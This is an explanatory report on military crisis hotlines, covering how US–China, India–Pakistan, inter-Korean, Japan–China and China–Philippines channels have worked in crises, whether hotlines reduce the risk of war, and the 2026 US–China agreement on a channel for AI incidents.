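Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced the agreement on an AI incident channel. On 26 September the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two militaries would also sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, which the White House had not listed among the visit's results. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal reported in *北京稱中美將簽軍事備忘錄 沒說是否建立新熱線 華府未證實* that the two sides were seeking channels at three levels: presidents, ministers and front-line commanders.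 It reported that the most important would connect US Indo-Pacific Command with China's Eastern Theater Command. The Chinese announcement did not make clear whether there would be a new hotline or only new rules for the existing ones.

Officials discussed crisis communication again in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Chinese Defence Ministry counted this as the working group's fourth meeting, while Diário de Notícias describes it as the first meeting of a group created after the September summit. The Chinese count fits the record better, since the group first met in October 2020. The Pentagon said the officials agreed on the value of "practical measures" and discussed additional channels, but it gave no details.

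Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, while officers from both countries were holding maritime safety talks in Shanghai. The memorandum was still unfinished on 3 December, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The delay appears to be on the American side. Kommersant's *SCMP*, citing the South China Morning Post, attributes it to disagreement among the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department over the memorandum's scope. By this account, Beijing had proposed the memorandum and was keen to have it.

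### Do Chinese officers need permission to talk?

According to Morris and Marcrum, calls go unanswered because senior PLA officers have no authority to speak to foreign militaries in a crisis until the Party's civilian leaders have approved their talking points. An officer who answers before then has nothing he is allowed to say, so it is safer not to answer.

This fits the first day of the Hainan crisis very well. The Foreign Ministry ignored the ambassador for 12 hours, and by the time it received him it had prepared five accusations and chosen an official to deal with him. It also fits the generals' calls of 2020 and 2021, which went ahead with time to prepare. And it would explain why the 2015 annex has the caller give the reason for a call in advance, since leaders can't approve an answer to a question they haven't seen.

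In 2001, officials in Beijing lacked reliable information as well as authority. Mulvenon reported in *Civil-Military Relations and the EP-3 Crisis* that many analysts at the time believed the PLA controlled what the leadership knew about the collision, which limited what the diplomats could do. Blair's account of five conflicting reports, some from civilian officials, suggests the problem was competing versions of events rather than a single version. Kan and Ackerman (2001) concluded in *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* that Jiang and his diplomats led the response and the military leaders followed. Whichever account is right, a duty officer in Beijing that morning could not have given a reliable answer about the cause of the collision, but if his superiors had allowed it, he could have confirmed that the plane had landed and the crew were alive.

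The evidence from 2001 is also old. Blair recalled that the Chinese at the seminar proudly presented a new system for managing crises. But Prueher thought a similar incident would be harder to resolve now, partly because he doubted that Xi had the kind of personal relationships that had helped with Jiang.

Waiting for permission cannot explain Beijing's refusal in February 2023, because Beijing had announced its decision. It is an even weaker explanation for what happened in August 2022.

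### Is silence a penalty?

Both cases look like political punishment. China said it cancelled talks because of Pelosi's visit and refused a call because of the balloon. The contacts resumed when the presidents met, not after a technical or procedural fix. China had also cut off military contacts for long periods during earlier disputes.

Beijing treats military talks partly as a sign of good relations, so they are among the first things it suspends when relations are bad. American officials tend to think militaries most need to talk when their governments are quarrelling. A Chinese Defence Ministry spokesman did tell China Daily that military communication could help both countries avoid miscalculations and manage risks. But because Washington finds the talks useful, suspending them also penalises it.

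The Hainan case does not fit the idea that Beijing uses silence to punish the United States. Chinese officials summoned the American ambassador that same evening and met him repeatedly over the next ten days. An American participant told The Wire China that Chinese censors quickly took down online calls for attacks on American diplomatic buildings, which they had not done after the Belgrade bombing. He took this as a sign that the leadership wanted to contain the dispute.

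### Does China think safety arrangements encourage American patrols?

Chinese officials have a more basic objection to crisis lines. American ships and aircraft patrol close to China, while Chinese ones do not patrol off California. If a hotline makes these patrols less dangerous for the United States, it may run more of them. Morris and Marcrum write that the PLA sees proposals for new channels as an excuse for provocative activity near waters and territory that China claims. On this view, the United States should prevent collisions by ending the patrols.

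Chinese statements have been consistent on this for 25 years. Tang wrote that the collision had "a certain necessity" because the Americans had ignored repeated protests about their reconnaissance flights. On 4 April 2001 he told Prueher to stop the flights immediately, and he repeated the demand on the day he accepted the letter. In June 2026, after the talks in Hawaii, the PLA agreed that effective communication helps front-line troops avoid miscalculation, but in the same statement it opposed "close-in reconnaissance and harassment targeting China", as Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2026) reported.

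This objection is not decisive, because it would apply whatever the state of relations, and China has accepted several safety arrangements. In 2014 the two militaries signed rules for encounters at sea and a system for announcing major military activities. They added rules for encounters in the air in 2015, and the DTL annex dates from the same year. Campbell wrote in October 2025, in a passage quoted by The Watch, that China had "resisted establishing and codifying even basic rules of the road". This overstates China's resistance to signing rules, whatever its pilots do in practice. In autumn 2026 Beijing was pressing for a new memorandum while Washington hesitated.

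The objection is better evidence of what China wants from a negotiation than of why its officials do not answer calls. It may have slowed the talks on the DTL, but it does not explain the timing of the refusals in 2022 and 2023, since American patrols had gone on for years before Pelosi's visit and continued after the contacts resumed.

### Does Beijing stall on purpose?

Morris and Marcrum go further and argue that China uses silence to gain an advantage, stalling until it is in the strongest position to negotiate. They rely on the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA textbook that advises officers to "carefully design the way, channel, timing, and degree of information release" and recommends displays of force and even a "small battle" to stop a larger war.

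The textbook is good evidence that PLA officers learn to treat communication as one instrument of pressure among several, but weaker evidence of why any particular call went unanswered. Officers also learn from the same passage that some transparency is necessary. American officials have deliberately stayed silent too, as in October 1973, when they did not explain a nuclear alert to Moscow. After the 2001 collision, Blair had good reason to suspect the worst, but he told the defence secretary that the Chinese were as surprised by it as the Americans were.

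No later case has repeated the conditions of that Sunday morning, when a pilot was missing, a foreign crew was on a Chinese base and nobody in Beijing was sure of the facts, so the reforms since then have had no public test of the same kind. *中美兩軍擬簽危機溝通備忘錄 北京稱將「盡快」完成*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, raises the similar question of whether commanders will really have the authority to use the channel under the 2026 memorandum when aircraft intercept each other, ships meet at close quarters or forces move around Taiwan.

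## How have hotlines between other rivals fared?

Whether commanders have the authority to talk is less of a problem between India and Pakistan, because the officers at each end of their main military line run the operations. That line has worked in several crises. The many lines between the two Koreas have been silent since 2023, and China's lines to Japan and the Philippines have worked poorly in emergencies.

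### India and Pakistan

The line connects the two armies' directors-general of military operations (DGMOs). Sethi (2024) writes in *Resilient Nuclear Crisis Communications* that it is more than 50 years old, which fits the usual date of 1971. The news site Nukta dates a dedicated DGMO hotline to 1990, perhaps because the officers got their own circuit then.

The Indian telephone is on the first floor of South Block, a government building in New Delhi. According to the Hindustan Times journalist Singh (2025), a major or lieutenant colonel is always on duty beside it, and nobody else may use it. When he lifts the receiver, a phone rings at Pakistan's army headquarters in Rawalpindi, 700 kilometres away, and a duty officer answers. There is also a scheduled call every Tuesday at 10 a.m., according to Open's *The All-Weather Hotline*. It mostly concerns the Line of Control, the military boundary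 that divides Kashmir.

The two armies have kept up this routine during crises. In January 2002, after gunmen had attacked India's parliament and both countries had massed troops at the border, the DGMOs held their Tuesday call as usual, Dawn reported. India had also deliberately kept the line open in 1999, when Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control near Kargil. V.P. Malik, India's army chief at the time, recalls in a book cited by Sethi that the Pakistani side at first pretended not to know about the intrusion. Once India began using air power, the Pakistanis spoke of defusing the situation. Malik thought the calls helped India understand Pakistani thinking even when the statements were false. The two armies later used the line to coordinate the Pakistani withdrawal.

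The DGMOs also used their hotline to arrange ceasefires along the Line of Control in 2003, 2013, 2018 and 2021. Local commanders have their own lines for smaller matters. In 2014 they used these lines to arrange the return of an Indian border guard after a river swept him into Pakistan.

The civilian lines have done much worse. The prime ministers of India and Pakistan have had a hotline since 1989, and Atal Bihari Vajpayee used it to call Nawaz Sharif more than once early in the 1999 Kargil conflict. Twenty years later, after a suicide bombing in Kashmir led to Indian air strikes on Pakistan, Prime Minister Imran Khan sent word through diplomats, instead of using the hotline, that he wanted to talk to Narendra Modi.

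In June 2004 India and Pakistan agreed to set up another hotline between their foreign ministries to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. Neither side is publicly known to have used the hotline, and India did not publicly admit the mistake until two days later. Sethi notes that the 2004 agreement concerned ballistic missiles, but thinks a call should have been common sense.

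During the terrorist attacks in Mumbai in November 2008, a hoaxer exploited the lack of a settled procedure by calling Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, on an ordinary telephone. In most accounts, he posed as India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, and threatened war, after which Pakistan put its air force on alert. Sethi describes him as posing as the Indian prime minister. If both governments had accepted such threats only over an agreed line, Zardari's staff would have had good reason to doubt the call.

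### The call of 10 May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed a group based in Pakistan and on 7 May struck targets there. India's director general of military operations, Rajiv Ghai, later said he had tried to contact his Pakistani counterpart just after the strikes to explain them, but the Pakistanis had brusquely turned him down and told him to expect a severe response. For the next three days the two countries attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft.

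On 10 May, according to India's foreign ministry, Pakistan requested a call through its High Commission in New Delhi at 12:37 p.m. because it was having technical difficulties with the hotline. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said in a statement quoted by Dawn that the two DGMOs spoke at 3:35 p.m. and agreed to stop all firing on land, in the air and at sea from 5 p.m. It took almost three hours to arrange the call, and then no more than 85 minutes to settle the terms and order their forces to stop.

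DW's *Violations reported after India-Pakistan ceasefire agreement* (2025) reported that Misri complained of repeated violations within hours of the ceasefire. The next call, planned for noon on 12 May, took place about five hours late. The Week's *‘Short, impolite’ chat* (2025) attributes the delay to Pakistan's wish to discuss matters beyond the officers' military mandate. By 15 May the DGMOs had spoken a third time and agreed to uphold the ceasefire, according to Daily Times' *Pakistan, India DGMOs hold third hotline contact, vow to maintain peace* (2025). Little is public about later calls.

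India and the United States disagree about who ended the fighting. President Donald Trump announced that American mediation had secured the ceasefire, and India and Pakistan then confirmed the ceasefire (Arms Control Association, *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that he and Vice President JD Vance had been in touch for two days with leaders on both sides, including both prime ministers (OPB, 2025). Pakistan thanked Trump, but Indian officials insisted, according to Business Today's *India, Pak agree to stop action on all fronts* (2025), that a direct military call, not diplomacy, had produced the agreement.

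These accounts are largely compatible, since the officers could have fixed the hour and the terms while American pressure helped persuade Pakistan to ask for the call, or India to take it. Trump made the first announcement, which suggests that Washington was following the arrangements closely but is not evidence that it caused them. India has long had a reason to play down any mediator, because it regards Kashmir as a matter for the two countries alone, and Trump had an obvious interest in claiming credit. The timing of the call is well documented, but Pakistan's reasons for changing its mind between 7 and 10 May are not.

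### The two Koreas

North and South Korea have more than 40 telephone lines between them. The first opened in September 1971 between their Red Cross societies, which needed to negotiate about families the Korean War had divided. Thirty-three lines run through Panmunjom, the border village where the two sides hold talks. Of these, five are for daily contact, 21 for negotiations, and the rest for air traffic, shipping and economic cooperation. Other lines connect the two militaries, and in April 2018 the governments added one between the offices of President Moon Jae-in and Kim Jong Un.

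In normal times South Korean officials called at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. each day, often just to check that somebody was there. North Korea cut the lines repeatedly from 1976 onwards. These are the most recent breaks:

| Calls stopped | Occasion | Calls resumed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Seoul suspended work at the joint industrial zone in Kaesong after a North Korean nuclear test | January 2018 |
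| June 2020 | Activists in the South sent propaganda leaflets across the border | July 2021 |
| August 2021 | The United States and South Korea held military exercises | October 2021 |
| April 2023 | North Korea gave no reason | Not by November 2026 |

The daily calls made silence easy to use as a signal. If nobody in the North picked up at nine, Seoul knew within minutes that something had changed. Cutting the lines hurt nobody and was easy to reverse, so Pyongyang could do it to show anger and later offer to restore them as a concession. Kim made that offer in September 2021, less than two months after his officials had stopped answering. But while the lines were cut, neither side could use them to deal with an accident, usually at a time when relations were bad enough to make one more likely.

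The current break has lasted much longer than the others in the table, and Kim has defined the two Koreas as hostile states since the end of 2023, so the silence is now closer to settled policy than to a protest about a particular event. On 19 June 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that the emergency hotlines and all other channels had been cut off, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea says all communication channels with DPRK cut off* (2026).

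Both sides have had to find other ways to communicate. During the break of 2016 to 2018, South Korean officials at Panmunjom read messages across the border through a megaphone. In October 2024 and June 2025, North Korea gave notice of construction work near the border over the telephone line of the American-led UN Command, which supervises the armistice on the southern side. These notices matter because the work brings North Korean soldiers up to, and sometimes over, the military demarcation line, whose exact position the two sides dispute.

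When the soldiers cross, South Korean troops warn them by loudspeaker and sometimes fire warning shots. Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's sister, claimed in October 2026 that the South had made 2,780 such broadcasts and fired 201 warning shots (Bahk, 2026, *Seoul dismisses Pyongyang's criticism of border warning shots as 'groundless'*). Seoul called the measures legitimate and defensive. Troops can use a loudspeaker to tell a soldier to turn back, but not to ask his commander why he is there.

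North and South Korea otherwise communicate through public statements. On 21 October Kim Yo Jong announced that propaganda loudspeakers would operate along the whole border within the month. The next day she said they would be "on standby". Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea's loudspeakers remain silent despite Kim Yo-jong's October warning* (2026) reports that observers interpreted the new wording as softer, and that the South Korean military had detected no broadcasts by 1 November. The observers may well be right, but Seoul had to infer the change from two press statements. South Korea's defence ministry cited the reliance on public statements as a sign that the military hotlines were completely severed (Xinhua's *S. Korea urges DPRK to return to dialogue* (2026)).

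Disagreements about facts make crises between the two Koreas even harder to manage. On 21 September 2026, a landmine injured three South Korean soldiers inside the Demilitarized Zone, the strip along the border. South Korea and the UN Command concluded that North Korea had deliberately planted mines south of the demarcation line. Pyongyang called the finding a fabrication. In early November, UN secretary-general António Guterres urged both sides to reopen their channels, including military ones, according to The Korea Times' *UN chief calls for restoration of inter-Korean communication channels amid DMZ tensions* (2026). Kim Yo Jong accused him of bias and rejected the appeal, the Bulgarian news site Fakti reported on 10 November.

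### Japan and China

Tokyo and Beijing negotiated their defence hotline after several close encounters. In January 2013 a Chinese warship aimed its fire-control radar, which guides weapons to a target, at a Japanese destroyer. In 2014 Chinese fighters twice flew unusually close to Japanese aircraft, according to USIP's *Japan-China Crisis Communications Are Improving but Face Challenges*. The two governments started a maritime and aerial communication mechanism in 2018, and the hotline between their defence ministries opened on 31 March 2023. The ministers first used it on 16 May, for about 20 minutes, to welcome its opening (Japan Ministry of Defense, *First telephone call of the Hotline Between Japan-China Defense Authorities*, 2023).

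That may have been the only call. Defence Blog's *Japan frustrated as China ignores crisis hotline calls* cites unnamed Japanese officials who said that nobody had used the line since, although Japan had sought talks after several incidents, including one in which a Chinese fighter came within about 45 metres of a Japanese patrol plane. The agreement reportedly allows up to 48 hours before a conversation begins, a condition that Beijing wanted and that resembles the US–China rules of 2015. The officials' account is one-sided and Defence Blog is a trade publication, but the Japanese government has not disclosed any later call.

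On 6 December 2025, fighters from the Chinese aircraft carrier *Liaoning* intermittently directed radar at Japanese F-15s for about 30 minutes, according to Japan. Relations were already bad because Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had said a month earlier that Japan's military could become involved if China moved against Taiwan. Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara declined to say whether anyone had used the hotline (Click2Houston's *Japan and Australia urge calm after Chinese radar locks on Japanese jets* (2025)). Sources told Jiji Press that it did not appear to be working (*Japan-China Hotline Seen Not Functioning after Radar Incident* (2025)). The two governments therefore probably had no useful conversation over the line, but these reports do not establish whether Japan called and China failed to answer.

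The two navies did communicate by ordinary ship's radio that day. Chinese media released a recording of a Chinese naval vessel telling a Japanese one that flight training was about to begin, and the Japanese ship acknowledged the message. On 10 December, Japan's Ministry of Defense (2025) confirmed that a ship had received a short notice, but said it did not give the exercise's scale or airspace. China had not issued the usual warnings to pilots and shipping either. Officials could have used a ministry hotline to share those details, or at least to request them. Instead the two governments argued in public about what the radio call had covered.

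The mechanism was also supposed to include annual meetings, but officials had held only three by then. Political contact had not recovered a year later, when Takaichi left China in November 2026 without formal talks with Xi Jinping, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi leaves China without summit with Xi on APEC sidelines*.

### China and the Philippines

The Chinese and Philippine foreign ministries agreed in January 2023 to set up a hotline for maritime incidents. On 5 August that year, Chinese coast guard ships used water cannon against Philippine boats taking supplies to Second Thomas Shoal, where Filipino marines live on a grounded warship. The Philippine foreign ministry said it tried for several hours to reach its Chinese counterpart over the hotline, without success.

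The two governments revised the arrangement on 2 July 2024, two weeks after a violent clash at the shoal in which a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. They agreed to open channels between representatives chosen by their leaders and between senior foreign ministry officials. The coast guards would also get a channel, but only after concluding a separate memorandum. It is unclear whether they have done so.

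Later that month the governments reached a provisional understanding on the supply missions, and the first mission under it passed without a clash. This is better evidence for agreeing on the disputed activity than for setting up the new telephone channels. In August 2025 a Chinese warship collided with a Chinese coast guard vessel while both chased a Philippine ship near Scarborough Shoal, another disputed reef. The Philippine crew offered help by radio, and Philippine officials said the Chinese never responded.

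### What did the answered lines have in common?

Regular contact helped the Indian and Pakistani directors general of military operations (DGMOs) because someone was always on duty and one more call was not alarming. Routine calls keep a line in working order, but they don't give either government a reason to keep it open. North and South Korea spoke twice a day, more often than the DGMOs had to, and their lines still went out of use.

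The authority of the person who answers matters too. A DGMO can pass a ceasefire order straight to the forces under his direction, although political leaders decide whether to stop fighting. A liaison officer at Panmunjom can only take a message, and Japanese officials suspect that working-level Chinese officers cannot even answer without permission.

The calls of May 2025 are the best evidence that a hotline helps end fighting only if both sides also want to stop. The telephone, the officers and the weekly routine did not change between 7 May, when Pakistan turned the Indian DGMO away, and 10 May, when Pakistan asked to talk. By 10 May both governments were ready for a ceasefire, whatever part Washington had played in that.

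Rivals do not always use a hotline, even when both want to avoid fighting. In October 2011 an Indian army helicopter strayed into Pakistani territory in bad weather. The two armies used the hotline between their directors general of military operations (DGMOs), and Pakistan let the helicopter go home the same day. Neither country wanted a fight over the Indian missile that landed in Pakistan in March 2022, but there is no public sign that they used the hotline.

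## Do hotlines reduce the risk of war?

Most crises between rivals end without war, so a peaceful outcome after a hotline message is weak evidence that the message helped. For example, the stray Indian missile of 2022 did not start a war, even though Pakistan reportedly prepared to strike back and there was no known hotline call. In a 2023 review for the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, *Call me, maybe? Hotlines and Global Catastrophic Risk*, Christian Ruhl found a clear theory of how hotlines should work but little evidence that they do.

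### What a message could do

Early supporters of the Moscow–Washington link thought neither superpower was likely to start a nuclear war on purpose. As Miller explains, they thought such a war would probably begin with an accident or a misjudgement, and that both leaders would then want to stop it. A hotline would let the leaders act on that shared interest even if they agreed about nothing else.

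Speed is the hotline's most obvious benefit, but it does not explain why leaders kept using it. Simon and Simon (2020) argue in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* that ordinary diplomatic communications had become as fast as the hotline by the late 1960s. That date may be slightly early, because in June 1967 an American report of a Soviet diplomat's warning still took hours to reach the White House from New York. Ordinary channels were faster by October 1973, and Nixon and Brezhnev used them for 22 of their 30 messages that month, but they sent the other eight over the hotline.

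A hotline can also correct a mistake, but only if somebody knows about the mistake. In November 1983, Ruhl writes, Soviet officials misread the NATO exercise Able Archer as preparation for an attack, and there is no known hotline message about the exercise. A government that is not planning an attack may have no idea that its rival expects one. The frightened side then has to ask, which means revealing its fear to the suspected attacker.

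Using the hotline may show that a leader considers a matter serious, and some scholars have suggested that it adds urgency or emphasis to a message an ambassador could have delivered. This works only if leaders use the line sparingly. Jimmy Carter began six exchanges with Brezhnev over it, including one in March 1977 meant to help talks on limiting nuclear arms. *Emotion norm violations in small communities* (Simon and Simon, 2024) finds that Carter broke at least one of the link's written or unwritten rules each time. Brezhnev at first hinted at the breaches or asked for a correction, and later began to break the rules himself. The paper concludes that repeated misuse weakens the rules.

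The last benefit is reassurance. In a 1984 article, Schelling argued that building the link was enough to show that both governments took the danger of accidental war seriously. He thought the link's main purpose was to restore "legitimate confidence in a crisis". The word "legitimate" matters because a leader who is about to attack also wants his rival to feel confident.

### Why a rival's word may be worthless

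A government that has fired a missile by accident will say so, but one that fired deliberately may also claim it was an accident, to delay the response. The claim is therefore evidence of an accident only to the extent that attackers are less likely to make it than governments that fired by accident.

Suppose a single missile from a rival country has landed in an empty field. Before any message arrives, the government that was hit puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 30%. It believes that 90% of accidents would be followed by a message saying the launch was an accident, and that 60% of attackers would send the same message. In 1,000 such cases, it would expect 300 attacks and 700 accidents, with 180 false messages and 630 true ones. The chance of an attack after a message would therefore be 180 out of 810, or about 22%.

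Now suppose the sender must include evidence that the receiving government can check, and only 10% of attackers could produce it. The government would then receive 30 false messages and the same 630 true ones, and the chance of an attack would fall to about 5%.

| What the government receives | Attacks | Accidents | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| A message without evidence | 180 | 630 | 22% |
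| No message, when none needs evidence | 120 | 70 | 63% |
| A message with checkable evidence | 30 | 630 | 5% |
| No such message, when evidence is expected | 270 | 70 | 79% |

If attackers sent the plain message as often as everyone else, 90% of the time, it would leave the estimate at exactly 30%.

Silence also raises the estimated chance of an attack, to about 63% in the plain-message case, because most governments with an innocent explanation would have given it. This holds only if the government knows that the line works and that its rival would use it. If half of all messages failed to get through, silence would raise the estimate only to about 35%. This is partly why the hourly tests on the Moscow link mattered and why silence from officials who need permission to speak is so hard to interpret.

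Once a government expects stronger proof that an incident was an accident, a rival that has had a real accident but can't yet document it looks guiltier than before. Beijing would have been in that position on the first day of the Hainan crisis, when it had five conflicting accounts of the collision.

These percentages are invented, and no leader could know what share of attackers would lie. But Johnson's denial in June 1967 that American aircraft had joined Israel's attack was close to the case where the recipient can check the claim. According to Simon and Simon, when the Egyptian ambassador repeated the accusation in Moscow, Kosygin rejected it, citing Johnson's personal word and Soviet intelligence, which had noticed nothing unusual. It is impossible to tell how much Johnson's word mattered beyond the intelligence.

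### Does the line itself make a message more believable?

Simon and Simon argue that the hotline lets two distrustful leaders act as if they trusted each other. Khrushchev's false assurances about Cuba had discredited the existing channels by 1962, and the new link gave later leaders a channel without that history. A leader who uses it changes his own behaviour in the hope that his rival will respond in kind, which sociologists call altercasting.

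They expect this to work only if both leaders regard the situation as a crisis, the exchange stays private between the two of them, and they don't already trust each other enough personally to manage without the line. The resulting trust lasts no longer than the crisis, and it disappears sooner if one side's actions keep contradicting its words.

Their best evidence is a change in Kosygin's tone. In a letter of 27 May 1967, he blamed Johnson in advance for any Israeli attack and threatened to help the victims, and he never answered Johnson's reply. Once the war began, he wrote over the hotline and appealed to the duty of all great powers to stop the fighting. The 1973 war also fits their argument, though the pattern was different. Nixon and Brezhnev already trusted each other when it started, so they used ordinary channels, and they turned to the hotline when Israel's ceasefire violations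 strained that trust.

A simpler explanation for Kosygin's change of tone is that his allies had started losing a war and he needed Johnson to restrain Israel. The theory also does not easily explain why Brezhnev sent his letter of 24 October 1973 through his ambassador. By then he was openly questioning Nixon's honesty, which, according to the theory, should have led him to use the hotline.

In an earlier paper, *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (2017), the same two scholars argued that Moscow attached no special diplomatic significance to the link. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that both sides understood it as a symbol of trust. It is plausible that a message gains something from coming over the hotline, but there is little evidence of a lasting or independent effect.

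### Limiting and ending a war

Schelling also wanted the hotline for use during a war. Two governments may both prefer a limited war to an unlimited one but be unable to agree on the limit. If they cannot talk, they have to settle on a limit that is obvious to both, such as a national border or a ban on nuclear weapons, which Schelling called a focal point. If the last obvious limit has been crossed, the next may allow far too much destruction. By talking, they can agree on a limit that neither would have guessed, such as a particular road or a ceasefire at a particular hour.

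Ending a war requires communication too, since each side has to know that the other will stop. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Miller quotes, Schelling wrote that probably no arms control measure was more critical than making sure enemies could still communicate after war broke out.

The existing lines may be least reliable for this purpose. A Harvard group warned in 1983 that the Moscow link might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange". In 1991 the strategist Desmond Ball reached a similar conclusion, noting that the link had not been designed to work in a war. Engineers have since replaced much of the equipment, but Ruhl thinks today's hotlines might still fail in a nuclear war, a cyberattack or a severe solar storm.

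Even so, Ruhl considers this the most valuable use of a hotline. A war with weapons of mass destruction could kill so many people that even a very small chance of stopping one early would be valuable. If a hotline had one chance in a thousand of preventing 100 million deaths in such a war, it would save 100,000 lives on average. The logic is sound, but nobody has a good estimate of that chance, and no nuclear-armed rivals have used a hotline in such a war.

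### The objections

An aggressor can use a hotline to deceive. Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, warned in 2020 that hotlines "can just be vehicles for propaganda and deception" and might make a crisis worse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Signal* also warns of faked voices or video and attacks on the equipment. But a government that wants to lie can also do so through an embassy or on television, and an agreed line at least makes it harder to carry out hoaxes like the 2008 call to Pakistan's president.

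The harder problem is that a hotline message can create false confidence. In the missile example, a government that treated an unsupported message as if it came with proof would put the chance of an attack at 5% when it was 22%. Patricia Lewis and colleagues at Chatham House, a London research institute, also cautioned in 2014 that a hotline works only if each side trusts the other to want the crisis resolved. The best protection is probably to keep talking while taking precautions that the rival can see are defensive. Johnson did something similar on 10 June 1967, when he replied calmly to Kosygin and moved the fleet.

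A hotline might also encourage governments to take more risks, because they expect to talk their way out of trouble. Chinese officials suspect the United States of this. Even a fairly small change in behaviour could cancel the hotline's benefit. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 military incidents would lead to war without a hotline, and eight with one. If the hotline encouraged governments to risk 25% more incidents, there would be 1,250 of them, and ten would again lead to war. There is little sign of such an effect in the public record, however. American patrols near China continued when Beijing was refusing calls, so they evidently did not depend on the prospect of a conversation.

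Finally, a leaders' line may draw presidents into incidents that naval officers could have settled. Schelling himself worried about "the mischievous influence of haste", and Miller notes that a vague message sometimes lets a leader back down without embarrassment. Miller proposes using lower-level lines to contain small incidents. That seems right for a collision at sea, but keeping a leader out of a serious crisis can also be dangerous. Simon and Simon argue that Nixon, who trusted Brezhnev, would have read the letter of 24 October 1973 less harshly than Kissinger did, and that the nuclear alert might have been avoidable. This is a reasonable guess, though Nixon was distracted by the Watergate scandal at the time.

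### How good is the evidence?

Officials who have had a hotline tend to value it. Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, said the Moscow link had "proved invaluable in major crises". But Ruhl points out that the public record could mislead in either direction, since governments may have released the flattering messages or kept the most successful uses secret.

The Six-Day War is the only crisis for which one researcher had a complete set of hotline messages. He classified 18 of the 21 messages (85.7%) as crisis management, one (4.8%) as a threat and two (9.5%) as mixed or unclear. Other counts put the total at 19 or 20, perhaps because scholars differ over whether to include a note from Secretary of State Dean Rusk that American operators sent over the line first. The figures show that the leaders mostly tried to calm the crisis, but not whether their messages worked. The single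 threat may have mattered more than several polite replies.

Simon and Simon studied two crises in detail, those of 1967 and 1973, and both ended without a clash between the superpowers. They chose these crises partly because documents were available, though they had few Soviet sources. This is a sensible way to develop a theory, but without a crisis that went badly for comparison, they cannot show that using the hotline made the difference. They acknowledge that deterrence, the military balance and each superpower's control over its allies also help explain the outcomes.

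Comparing rivals with and without hotlines would not settle whether hotlines reduce the risk of war. Governments that agree to build one are already willing to talk, and that willingness could explain both the hotline and the peaceful outcome. The comparison could also be biased against hotlines, because rivals are most likely to want one when they expect crises, so countries with hotlines may have more crises than those without. The spread of hotlines is not good evidence that they work either, since a government may want one for prestige or as an easy way to appear responsible.

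Ruhl's most promising case of a hotline averting war dates from 28 December 1984, when a Soviet missile launched by mistake crashed in Finland. By one account, the missile had seemed to be heading for Hamburg, and Moscow used the hotline to warn Washington. Ruhl says there is little historical evidence for this account. Even if Moscow sent the warning, it is unclear whether the United States was considering any response that the warning could have prevented.

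A wargame could provide the missing comparison. Researchers would give several groups of players the same crisis and count how often each group escalated. Some groups would have a reliable hotline, some an unreliable one and some none. In January 2023 Ruhl knew of no such experiment. Players who risk nothing might behave differently from real leaders, but the results would not depend on which governments had chosen to build a line.

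Miller thinks a hotline is worth having as insurance, even without proof that it works. The equipment costs so little that even a small reduction in risk would justify it, unless the line encouraged recklessness or deception on a scale that nobody has documented. Ruhl agrees that hotlines could be valuable but sees little benefit in adding more, since the most dangerous pairs of rivals already have them. He would rather fund research into whether hotlines work, and into why Chinese officials do not answer, before anyone pays to make the equipment survive a war.

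## What have the United States and China agreed about AI incidents?

The United States and China agreed to another line in September 2026. It is meant to let either government alert the other to a serious event involving an AI system, which none of their existing lines was designed to do. Each government has published only one sentence about the agreement, so most of what is known comes from officials' remarks before and after the summit.

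### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

Officials from the two governments first met to talk specifically about AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks six months earlier in California, where they also restored military contacts. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and complained about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation, led by a foreign ministry official responsible for North America, protested against American restrictions on Chinese technology. The two sides announced no agreement and held no second round before Biden left office. The most likely reason is that each side had come to discuss a different problem, and the United States was not going to change the export controls that China objected to.

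When they met in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Both governments included the point in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement created no channel and no way to check compliance.

Donald Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 was the first by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). Four days after Trump left, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the time, the White House had not formally announced the agreement, but Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had confirmed it informally (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New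 U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*).

In July, Reuters reported that the talks would take place before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September and that Bessent would lead the American side. Expectations were low, and Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought the officials would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier (most capable) AI model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

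### The New York talks and the Washington summit

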